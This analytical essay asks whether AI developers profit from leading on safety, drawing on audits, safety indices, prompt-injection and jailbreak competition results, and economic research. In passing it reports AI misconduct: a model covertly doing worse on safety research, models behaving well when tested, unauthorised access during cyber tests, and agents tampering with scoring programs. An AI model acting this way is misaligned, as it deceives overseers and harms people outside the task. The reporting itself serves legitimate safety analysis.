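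A careful AI developer can face a similar problem. Suppose a year's use of an agent is worth $120,000 to a company if the developer was careful and $80,000 if it was careless. Serving the company costs the careful developer $105,000 and the careless one $70,000. If buyers could tell them apart and paid what each agent was worth, the careful developer would earn $15,000 and the careless one $10,000. If buyers can't tell them apart, they will pay either developer at most the average, $100,000. At that price, the careful developer loses $5,000 on each customer, while the careless one makes $30,000. The careful developer can stop the loss by cutting its testing, and once buyers realise that both are careless, the price drops to $80,000.

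Imperfect information can be enough to prevent this. Suppose a public rating puts the careful developer first with probability *r*, and buyers adjust what they pay accordingly. The careful developer's average price, in dollars, is then

80,000 + 40,000 × (r² + (1 − r)²)

It breaks even if the rating is right 75% of the time. At 70%, it still loses $1,800 on each customer.

Real buyers also pay for capability, so a developer with an excellent coding model can afford safety work that they never notice.

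### What a buyer can check

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for goods whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using them. For example, a patient who has had an appendix removed may never know whether the operation was necessary. According to *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011), some economists also apply the term to how a product was made, such as whether a tuna fleet avoided harming dolphins. A model's safety for third parties is much like this second case, because a law firm gets the same contract summaries whether or not the developer tested whether its model would help with weapons.

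Safety properties differ in how easily a buyer can check them.

| Safety property | What a buyer can do | When the buyer finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the buyer's own work | Try the model on tasks with known answers | Before buying |
| Resistance to hijacking | Hire testers to attack the agent | Partly before buying, partly from incidents |
| Care with confidential data | Read the contract and ask for a security audit | Sometimes only after a leak |
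| Hidden misalignment | Very little | Possibly never |
| Contribution to a catastrophe | Very little | Too late |

Hidden misalignment means that a model has aims its developer didn't intend but behaves well when it seems likely to be caught.

Testing works best for failures that happen often. If an agent fails a share *p* of its tasks, the chance that it completes *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. A buyer who wants to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 1,000 tasks needs to see it complete about 3,000 tasks in a row without a failure. For a limit of one in a million, the buyer needs about three million. A large company might be able to run the first test, but nobody can use this method for a catastrophe that might happen once in a thousand years.

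Running more tests may not reveal hidden misalignment. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, so its test results aren't a fair sample of its behaviour in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Customers can't search a developer's records for faults in its models, and even the developer can miss them. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its monitors had mostly failed to notice a model doing worse work on safety research without saying so. In July, Anthropic announced three cases of unauthorised access, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found some that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of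 recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts, which found no further cases as serious.

### What outside assessors have found

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their judgment solely on the company's internal report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They considered the report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment with confidence and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

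This estimate gives a buyer little reason to pay extra for Anthropic's safety competence, since a careless developer with equally limited models might have received a similar one. The reassurance may not last either, because capability is getting harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, a model of the same class as Fable 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit to the model's abilities from the results. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples, missing from the public version of the report, suggesting that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a buyer would conclude from the public version alone.

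The review covers one developer and was, in its own words, "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it but redacted nothing. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used internally at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Buyers would learn more from an assessment of the products these companies sell. xAI and the Chinese developers did not participate in the pilot.

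The best-known comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. In July, it graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

| Developer | Overall score | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C | D |
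| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D− | F |
| Z.ai (China) | 0.88 (D−) | C− | F |
| Alibaba | 0.87 (D−) | C− | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | D− | F |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 (F) | F | F |

The overall ranking can mislead a buyer who cares about only some of these areas. Meta ranked above Alibaba overall but did worse on current harms. Anthropic led OpenAI overall, but about 60% of that lead came from governance and information sharing, if we convert the letter grades to numbers and weight all six areas equally. The Future of Life Institute placed OpenAI first in risk assessment because OpenAI used a broader set of tests and worked with various outside testers. Good governance may well lead to safer models, but a developer can also raise its grade by publishing more about the same model. According to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), the scores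 don't certify how safely any particular model performs in use.

Government institutes also test models. The UK's AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards that come with Fable 5 were off. The test therefore revealed behaviour that a demonstration for customers wouldn't, but it didn't measure the safety of the product they can buy. To choose between developers, a buyer would also need results for rival models tested under the same conditions.

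No company seems to have said publicly that it chose a developer because of METR's reviews, the index or the institute's tests. Certificates would suit purchasing departments better, because they fit on a checklist. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages its AI work, so its certificate doesn't measure how often attacks on a model succeed. AIUC-1, a newer standard from a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, applies to AI agents and links testing to insurance. But the company that builds an agent may get its model from any of several developers, so the agent's certificate doesn't show how much the model's developer contributed to its safety. A pass-or-fail certificate also doesn't show whether a developer exceeded the pass mark.

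Insurers can't easily tell which developers are safer either. Akerlof argued that older Americans struggled to buy medical insurance because higher prices drove away the healthier customers and left insurers with the sicker ones. If an insurer charged every developer $40 million a year, a careful one with expected claims of $20 million might go without cover. The insurer would then be left with the careless developers and would have to charge more.

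### Whether reputation can replace inspection

Klein and Leffler's argument that a valuable reputation keeps sellers honest assumes that buyers find out about cheating. Dulleck and colleagues tested what happens when buyers mostly can't. In their experiment, 936 people played buyers and sellers. A buyer needed either a cheap or an expensive treatment but didn't know which. The seller knew, and could provide the cheap treatment while charging for the expensive one.

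In some groups, a rule representing legal liability required sellers to provide a sufficient treatment, and this made a crucial difference. Letting buyers verify which treatment they had received had a minor effect at best, and letting them recognise sellers from earlier rounds had little effect. Competition lowered prices, but sellers who weren't liable still often provided too little treatment.

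These buyers at least learned afterwards when a treatment had failed, while AI customers would not learn about hidden misalignment. But the buyers knew only how a seller had treated them, and AI customers can also read about other companies' incidents. In experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran, cited by Dulleck and colleagues, buyers could see a product's quality after buying it, and reputation did improve quality. Reputation should therefore do more to improve protection against errors and obvious hijacks than protection against catastrophe.

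Reputation also works best when the product stays the same. Akerlof mentions highway restaurant chains, where travellers trust the hamburger because they have eaten it at another branch. Frontier developers replace their models so often that a customer may be relying on a reputation based on an earlier model.

In experiments published by the US Federal Trade Commission, the need to win repeat purchases wasn't enough to make sellers supply good quality, but a requirement to label products truthfully was. A law that made developers publish accurate test results might therefore improve safety more than reputation does, though only for properties that somebody can test.

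### Promises that cost money

A developer can also show that it is careful by making sacrifices. Amodei made this case in October 2026 in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had listed reasons to doubt Anthropic. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's examples included strict biological filters, a delay to Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these were sacrifices.

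An expensive act distinguishes a careful developer only if it would cost a careless one more. A gift of stock costs both the same, but a binding promise to stop training for a month whenever tests find a serious danger would cost a careless developer more, because it is more likely to have to pause. Suppose a pause costs $840 million, as in the earlier estimate, and that a careful developer has a 5% chance of needing one and a careless developer a 30% chance. The promise would then cost the careful developer an expected $42 million and the careless one $252 million. If buyers' trust is worth $100 million to either developer, only the careful one will make the promise. Outsiders would have to run the tests, though, because a careless developer could otherwise avoid pausing by not looking for dangers.

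Developers have been weakening promises of this kind. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned commitments to pause. Calvin's list included Anthropic's decision to drop its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a reasonable concern when the science is changing quickly, but a careless developer can also make a promise it is free to withdraw.

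### What auditors can tell buyers

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving six METR staff almost the same access to its internal tools as its own risk assessment team, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. Outside scrutiny had already helped, since Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing records for METR.

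Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. These are good reasons not to treat METR like a bank regulator, but it has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

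Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about keeping control of their models are too imprecise for an auditor to confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge both the developer and the evaluator.

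Publishing the evidence can also help rivals. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That evidence concerned how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but a developer with better safety methods has a similar reason for secrecy. Cotra hopes that developers will learn enough from each other's published evidence to replicate each other's safety practices. That would be good for safety, but it would also help rivals catch up sooner, so a developer that publishes enough evidence to convince buyers it is safer may lose part of its lead.

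## How fast a lead in safety disappears

How quickly rivals catch up depends on what they are copying. An engineer can read a paper about misuse filters in an afternoon, but building a filter that stops attackers without annoying customers takes much longer. By then, the leader may have replaced its model. It also matters whether any developer is ahead.

### Who is ahead

Public competitions probably give the best comparison of how well agents resist hijacking, because participants keep inventing new attacks. In late 2025 the AI security company Gray Swan ran one with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several developers. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, without knowing which model they were attacking.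 In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and gave the user no hint of it.

Participants succeeded in 0.5% of their attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8% on Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 8.5% on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI's models also did much better than most. Real attackers would succeed less often, since the participants could read the agent's conversation and knew which action to aim for.

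Participants didn't put equal effort into every model, so Dziemian and colleagues also collected 2,679 successful attacks and tried them on all the models, plus two new ones.

| Model | Share of collected attacks that worked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (newcomer) | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% |
| Alibaba's Qwen3 VL 235B | 53% |

This comparison slightly favors Gemini 3 Pro, because every attack had succeeded against at least one of the original 13 models and the researchers chose none for succeeding against the models added later.

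CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the stronger models tended to work on the weaker ones, but not the other way round. The few attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 worked on Opus 4.5. The gap therefore doesn't seem to come from the models having different weaknesses.

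The non-profit FAR.AI estimated the cost of breaking four models' safeguards against misuse. It ran the same automated attacks on each model, looking for a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, July 2026) puts the cost of a jailbreak that worked in every area at $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one with these attacks would cost more than $14,000. These estimates assume an attacker with FAR.AI's tools and little expertise, so a skilled attacker might pay much less.

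Google's newer models look better, though the tests differ. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a single attempt to get help with biological weapons succeeded 6.2% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 2.9% against GPT-6.2 Astra, both from November 2026. For chemical weapons, the figures were 5.7% and 1.4%. Gray Swan's public contest that month covered 24 models, and the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

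Some Chinese developers have improved too. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models far more vulnerable to hijacking than leading American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked that model. GLM-5.2 also resisted an automated attacker better than other open-weight models (models anyone can download and run), but not as well as the closed American ones. It still answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models.

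The Future of Life Institute's broader grades of company practice show no sign of the weaker companies catching up between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic's score went from 2.67 to 2.66 and OpenAI's from 2.31 to 2.28, while the average for Meta, xAI, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek fell from about 1.08 to 0.84. The institute used 35 indicators in December and 37 in July, so small changes mean little.

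Anthropic and OpenAI share a lead in safety. A bank that finds Grok too easy to hijack can buy a much better-defended model from either company, which limits what each can charge for safety.

### Three methods that spread

In training from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the main model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in June 2017, using it to train simulated robots and programs that play video games. OpenAI applied it to a large language model in InstructGPT, announced in January 2022. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

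This result gave rivals a commercial reason to copy a method that had begun as safety research. Anthropic described its own version in April 2022, DeepMind in September 2022, and Meta and Alibaba in 2023. Anthropic's quick start is weak evidence of how fast an outsider could have copied the method, because Dario Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper.

The data has spread much less widely than the method. Anthropic released some of its human preference comparisons in 2022. Meta released Llama 2 for download and published a long account of its training, but did not release the more than one million comparisons it had collected.

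Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022. By September 2023 Google researchers had reported that feedback from a model could work about as well as human feedback for training a model to summarise text, though they did not use written principles in Anthropic's sense. Hugging Face released a replication with code and data in February 2024. In December 2024 DeepSeek wrote that it had used the approach in training its V3 model.

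Anthropic published its principles in May 2023 but not its full production recipe, and using the published part doesn't guarantee a good result. Xue Zhang tried the method on a small Llama 3 model in 2025. Successful attacks fell by about 41%, but the model became roughly 10% less helpful and showed signs of collapse, deterioration that can happen when a model trains on its own poor output. A larger model might have avoided this.

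Misuse filters spread differently because companies gave away finished products. OpenAI had offered a filter as a free online service since August 2022 without releasing its weights. In December 2023 Meta released Llama Guard, a filter that anyone could download, run and adapt. Google followed with ShieldGemma in July 2024, Alibaba with Qwen3Guard in September 2025 and OpenAI with gpt-oss-safeguard a month later.

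| What spread | Starting point | Later use or release | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback for language models | OpenAI, January 2022 | Anthropic, April 2022 | 3 months |
| | | DeepMind, September 2022 | 8 months |
| | | Meta, July 2023 | 18 months |
| | | Alibaba, September 2023 | 20 months |
| Constitutional AI | Anthropic, December 2022 | Google (related method), September 2023 | 9 months |
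| | | Hugging Face, February 2024 | 14 months |
| | | DeepSeek, December 2024 | 24 months |
| Filters with open weights | Meta, December 2023 | Google, July 2024 | 7 months |
| | | Alibaba, September 2025 | 21 months |
| | | OpenAI, October 2025 | 22 months |

The median lag is 16 months, but most rivals could probably have moved faster. A company may use a method for months before writing about it, and some of these companies had other priorities. OpenAI already knew how to build a filter, since it had one before Meta did, but it took 22 months to decide to release the weights of a new one.

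The best safety filters have stayed private. Anthropic described its Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025 without releasing them. OpenAI announced a monitor for biological requests with its o3 model that April, a month before Anthropic put its own filters on Claude Opus 4. The two companies were probably working on the problem at the same time, and neither needed the other's weights to build its filters.

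### What staff take with them

Knowledge that a company leaves out of its papers can still reach rivals when its employees change jobs. California, where most American frontier developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. A researcher who moves can't legally take code or training data, but can remember which approaches failed, and that may save the new employer months.

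The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's hires were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and the ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1. These figures aren't specific to safety staff, and they predate much of the recent bidding for researchers.

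Even good retention may not keep a secret for long. Suppose ten people know why a filter works, and half of those who leave go to a rival. If each has a 20% chance of leaving within two years, as SignalFire's figure for Anthropic would suggest, the chance that at least one goes to a rival is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

At OpenAI's rate of departure, the figure is about 84%. The calculation assumes that people leave independently, but colleagues often leave together. It also assumes that each person knows the whole answer, when one person may know only part of it.

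A developer that gains safety skill by hiring can lose it when other companies hire those people away. Anthropic gained a lot of safety experience through hiring. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for aligning very capable models, joined in May 2024. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had worked on training from human feedback, joined that August but left about six months later.

A rival that hires one researcher doesn't get the rest of the team, and a filter may depend as much on the investigators and engineers who work on it as on the training method.

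### Sharing the tests

Developers and governments also share tools for finding faults. In 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, a program for testing AI models, which CAISI used to assess GLM-5.2. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which uses one model to probe another in simulated conversations and a third to grade them. A rival can install such a tool in a day, though its staff still have to decide what to test and how to fix the faults they find.

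In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests each had run on the other's models. Each company learned where it was behind without hiring anyone. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of how often models invent facts, which made them accurate but less useful.

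*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American developer Reflection, lists six rounds of Gray Swan's hijacking contest between late 2025 and August 2026. Reflection is also sponsoring a contest alongside larger developers, so a relative newcomer can have its model attacked by the same people who attack Claude and GPT.

After the 2025 contest, however, the organisers gave the full set of attacks only to the two government institutes. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. This happens to favour the leader, because the attacks that beat Opus 4.5 were the most likely to work on other models and so would have been especially useful to rivals. Anthropic was the only developer that received them.

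Public rankings may shorten the lag by embarrassing developers that are behind. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index on 1 December and a list of risks drawn up with Nvidia and Microsoft. A model scores well if it refuses harmful requests but answers similar harmless ones, so a developer can't reach the top with a model that refuses everything. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out data privacy and bias for now. It will probably do more to spread basic refusals than the skills that distinguish the leaders.

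### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy the model instead of the methods, by training its own model on the other model's outputs, which is called distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of using outputs from Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3, according to the AI news site The Decoder. The site suggests that Kimi K3 may have learned mostly from answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, which would explain why it does well on general benchmarks but poorly at cyberattacks.

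If that's right, safety behaviour should be just as patchy. A student model can learn to refuse from examples of refusals, but a developer that wants useful answers has reason to leave refusals out of the training data. The developer also doesn't get the teacher model's separate misuse filters.

The safety tax experiments of Huang and colleagues provide a partial test. A Qwen model became much more harmful after reasoning training on about 1,000 worked solutions, which in this version came from DeepSeek's R1. R1 was easy to attack, so a model trained to copy Claude might have turned out safer. Still, the solutions were mostly to mathematics and science problems and gave the Qwen model almost no practice in refusing requests.

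Researchers, some of them at Anthropic, reported in July 2025 that a student model can pick up traits that aren't visible in the teacher's examples. For instance, a liking for owls can pass through lists of numbers that have nothing to do with owls. But this worked reliably only when teacher and student had started from the same base model. Moonshot builds its own base models, so it probably couldn't obtain the less visible parts of Claude's good behaviour this way.

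A developer can deliberately collect refusals, as Huang and colleagues did, though this made their model much worse at reasoning. Resistance to determined attackers seems much harder to copy, because it depends on attacks that the teacher's ordinary answers don't contain.

Distillation therefore probably shortens a leader's advantage in capability more than its advantage in safety. That isn't necessarily good for the leader, because customers who care mainly about capability get a cheaper alternative sooner, while the leader is still paying for the safety work.

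### A new model every few months

A developer can also lose its safety lead without competitors copying it, because new models replace the ones it tested. Model versions less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so a good safety result from the previous winter applied to a product that earned little of that revenue. The developer keeps its tests, data and experienced staff, but it has to find out whether they are effective on the new model.

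A developer's newer model can lack a safety property that an earlier one had. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was framed as safety research and about 16% when it was framed as improving capabilities. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had essentially no such gap. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results, but couldn't identify the exact cause.

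Few customers do safety research, so the fault may not have lost OpenAI many sales. But it weakened a safety property that the previous model had, and no rival caused this. It could also slow OpenAI's next round of safety work if staff use the model for it. The case fits Dierickx and Cool's account of know-how, which decays unless it is constantly renewed.

Weaknesses can also carry over from one model to the next. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) got past DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards in 98% to 100% of tests in every area they tried. A public jailbreak written for the model's predecessor worked without changes. DeepSeek could have tested for this jailbreak before release, so its success suggests that the company gave the problem low priority.

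New models also give lagging developers a chance to improve. Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores them. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Two of its successors, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 18.6% and 8.0%. The models may differ in more than age, so we can't credit all of the drop to better safety work. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and OpenAI and Anthropic models had the seven lowest rates.

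Tests become outdated as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models already do so well on the commonly used robustness tests that the tests can no longer measure progress. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find new weaknesses. A rival with a perfect score on the old tests might seem to have caught up while still failing against an attacker like that.

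*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) ran a hijacking test that used hidden instructions to tamper with the way an agent does its task. The test includes models from several dates, so it gives a rough idea of how the leader and followers change relative to each other.

| Model | Released | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 23.2% |
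| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 17.4% |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 12.9% |

Moonshot and Z.ai took eight or nine months to beat Sonnet 4, while Anthropic had nearly halved its own rate in four months. But GLM-5 came close to Sonnet 4.5 within only five months. CAISI puts the American lead over China in general capability at roughly eight months, so on this test the safety lag is no longer than the capability lag. This is only one test, though, and it didn't use attacks that hundreds of people had tailored over several weeks.

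The same test offers weak evidence that a published safety method may help some developers' models more than others. Spotlighting is a published defence that marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's instructions. It cut the success rate of attacks on Sonnet 4.5 from 11.1% to 8.1%, but left the rate for Kimi K2.5 at about 17%. Perhaps Anthropic's training had prepared its model to use such marks, though the difference could also be noise.

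### The effort of switching

A developer may keep its customers for a while after rivals have matched its safety, because changing models takes work. In an October 2026 VentureBeat survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees, 47% said their company had replaced the model in a working system within the past year (Marshall, 2026, *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*). Of those whose company had done so, 70% said the change had needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 36% said more than a month. Only 13% said it had taken almost no effort.

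In 45% of the swaps to a new model, either performance dropped and the company had to rework the application, or the company went back to the old model. Ben Kus, the chief technology officer of Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to one model and that a new one sometimes "just maybe acts differently".

This effort protects whichever developer already has the customer, even if its agent is less safe. In the invoice example, a company that counted all its losses would lose $25,000 a year less with Developer A's agent than with Developer B's improved one. Suppose the company already uses B's agent, A charges the same price, and switching would cost $30,000 in engineers' time. The company would need more than 14 months to recover that cost, so it should keep B's agent if it expects B to catch up within a year.

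If the company already uses A, the same $30,000 discourages it from leaving once B has caught up. A can then charge somewhat more than B for a time, but the company is paying the extra to avoid switching rather than for better safety.

Frequent model releases weaken this protection. Moving to another developer and taking a newer version from the same one can both require new prompts and tests, and VentureBeat didn't separate companies that did one from those that did the other. PayPal now customises its models less, partly because it would have to repeat the work for each new model. A company that must retest its application anyway can also test a rival developer's model with little extra work.

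### Estimates of the lag

The record is too thin for precise estimates, but it does suggest that methods, tools and team skill spread at different speeds.

| What a rival needs | Estimated lag | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A published method | 3 months to 2 years | The histories of human feedback and Constitutional AI |
| A released tool | Days | Filters and test programs that anyone can download |
| Its own version of a private tool | 3 to 16 months | OpenAI's biological monitor, Meta's Llama Guard |
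| Team skill, if the rival makes it a priority | About 6 to 12 months | Hijacking results for GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, work on the strongest safeguards |
| Team skill, if it doesn't | More than 18 months | Google's and xAI's safeguards in July 2026 |

The estimates for skill are the least certain. In July 2026, 18 months after Anthropic described its filters, FAR.AI could still break Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 cheaply. This delay may not show that the skill is hard to copy, because every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack, with defences that were public and already in use at other developers. FAR.AI says the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment.

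UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) likewise concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources a company puts into them. One of its experts needed 10 minutes to find a way past one leading system's defences against biological misuse. For another system, released six months later, it took more than seven hours. UK AISI doesn't say whether the same company made both. Either way, the 18 months may reflect how little Google and xAI wanted to catch up rather than how long they would need.

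The profit from a safety lead depends mostly on how quickly the nearest rival catches up. A customer who leaves Anthropic over price can go to OpenAI if its model is equally safe, even if xAI's is not. In the earlier example of a $1 billion safety programme that earned an extra $600 million a year, the developer broke even if rivals took about 23 months to copy it. If the nearest rival catches up after six months, the extra profit is worth only about $280 million by the same formula. If the effort of switching keeps customers for another six months, it is worth about $545 million.

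A developer would do better if the programme cost less, or if most of the work carried over to its next model. Anthropic and OpenAI may both be in that position, as they have led most of these comparisons for a year despite replacing their models several times. But they have kept pace with each other, so their sustained lead has done more to separate them from xAI and DeepSeek than to give either a price advantage over its closest competitor.

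## Whether capabilities and safety records gave lasting advantage in other industries

Companies have sold access to frontier models for only a few years, which is too short a time to tell whether an advantage in safety lasts. Older industries have longer records. Strategy researchers have compared thousands of firms to see whether those with better resources and skills earn higher profits. Economists have studied what happened to airlines, factories and chemical companies after accidents and safety reforms.

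### Whether good resources go with good results

Crook, Ketchen and colleagues (2008), in *Strategic resources and performance*, combined 125 studies of the resource-based view, covering more than 29,000 organisations. They put the correlation between a firm's strategic resources and its performance at 0.22. If both follow bell curves, a firm with better resources than the median firm also performs better than the median with probability

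1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where *r* is the correlation. At 0.22 this is 57%, compared with 50% if resources made no difference.

The correlation rose to 0.29, and the probability to 59%, when the resources met the theory's criteria and the measure of performance didn't depend on who kept the gain. If a safety team saved its developer $100 million a year and then negotiated $60 million of extra pay, a study of profits would record only $40 million of the improvement, while a study that counts failures would record all of it.

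Crook and colleagues read their result as strong support for the theory, but Newbert, David and Han (2014), in *Rarely pure and never simple*, point out that other researchers call effects of this size "modest" or "weak at best". They also doubt that an average means much when studies measure performance so differently. In one set of 55 studies, they counted 57 measures of performance, 32 of which appeared in only one study. The choice of measure can decide the result. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, Anthropic did very well by revenue growth and badly by operating profit.

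*Empirical research on the resource‐based view of the firm* (Newbert, 2007) reviewed those 55 studies and found only modest support for the theory overall, with about 53% of the statistical tests supporting it. If resources had no effect, only a few per cent of tests would find a significant benefit by chance. But journals prefer positive results, so the published tests probably overstate the support. Around 70% of the tests of capabilities, meaning things a firm can do, supported the theory, compared with fewer than 40% of the tests of resources that a firm merely holds. This is mildly encouraging for safety competence, which consists largely of things a developer can do.

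Klein (2007), in *Empirical Research in the RBV*, quotes Richard Arend, who reviewed 60 papers and found no satisfactory test of the resource-based view. Arend wanted a test to measure the benefits of a firm's resources, subtract their cost, show that they meet the theory's criteria, and account for higher-level resources that might explain the result. To apply this test to Anthropic, a researcher would have to separate sales due to safety from sales due to coding skill and deduct the safety team's pay. They would also have to show that OpenAI couldn't have built the same safety skill, and rule out good management as the cause of both the safety and the sales.

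Bergh, D'Oria and colleagues (2025), in *Is knowledge really the most important strategic resource?*, combined 348 samples containing 248,136 observations of firms. Knowledge was more strongly associated with performance than any other kind of resource. Its association was strongest with growth, followed by stock market performance and then financial performance. Safety competence is mostly knowledge, so a developer that has it might grow faster without keeping much extra profit.

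### Skills that renew themselves

A safety team has to rebuild its defences with every model, so the research on dynamic capabilities is closer to its situation. *Dynamic Capabilities and Organizational Performance* (Fainshmidt, Pezeshkan and colleagues, 2016) combined earlier studies and found a correlation of 0.296 between these capabilities and performance, almost the same as the best result for resources. Higher-order capabilities, which help a firm develop its other capabilities, had a stronger link to performance than lower-order ones.

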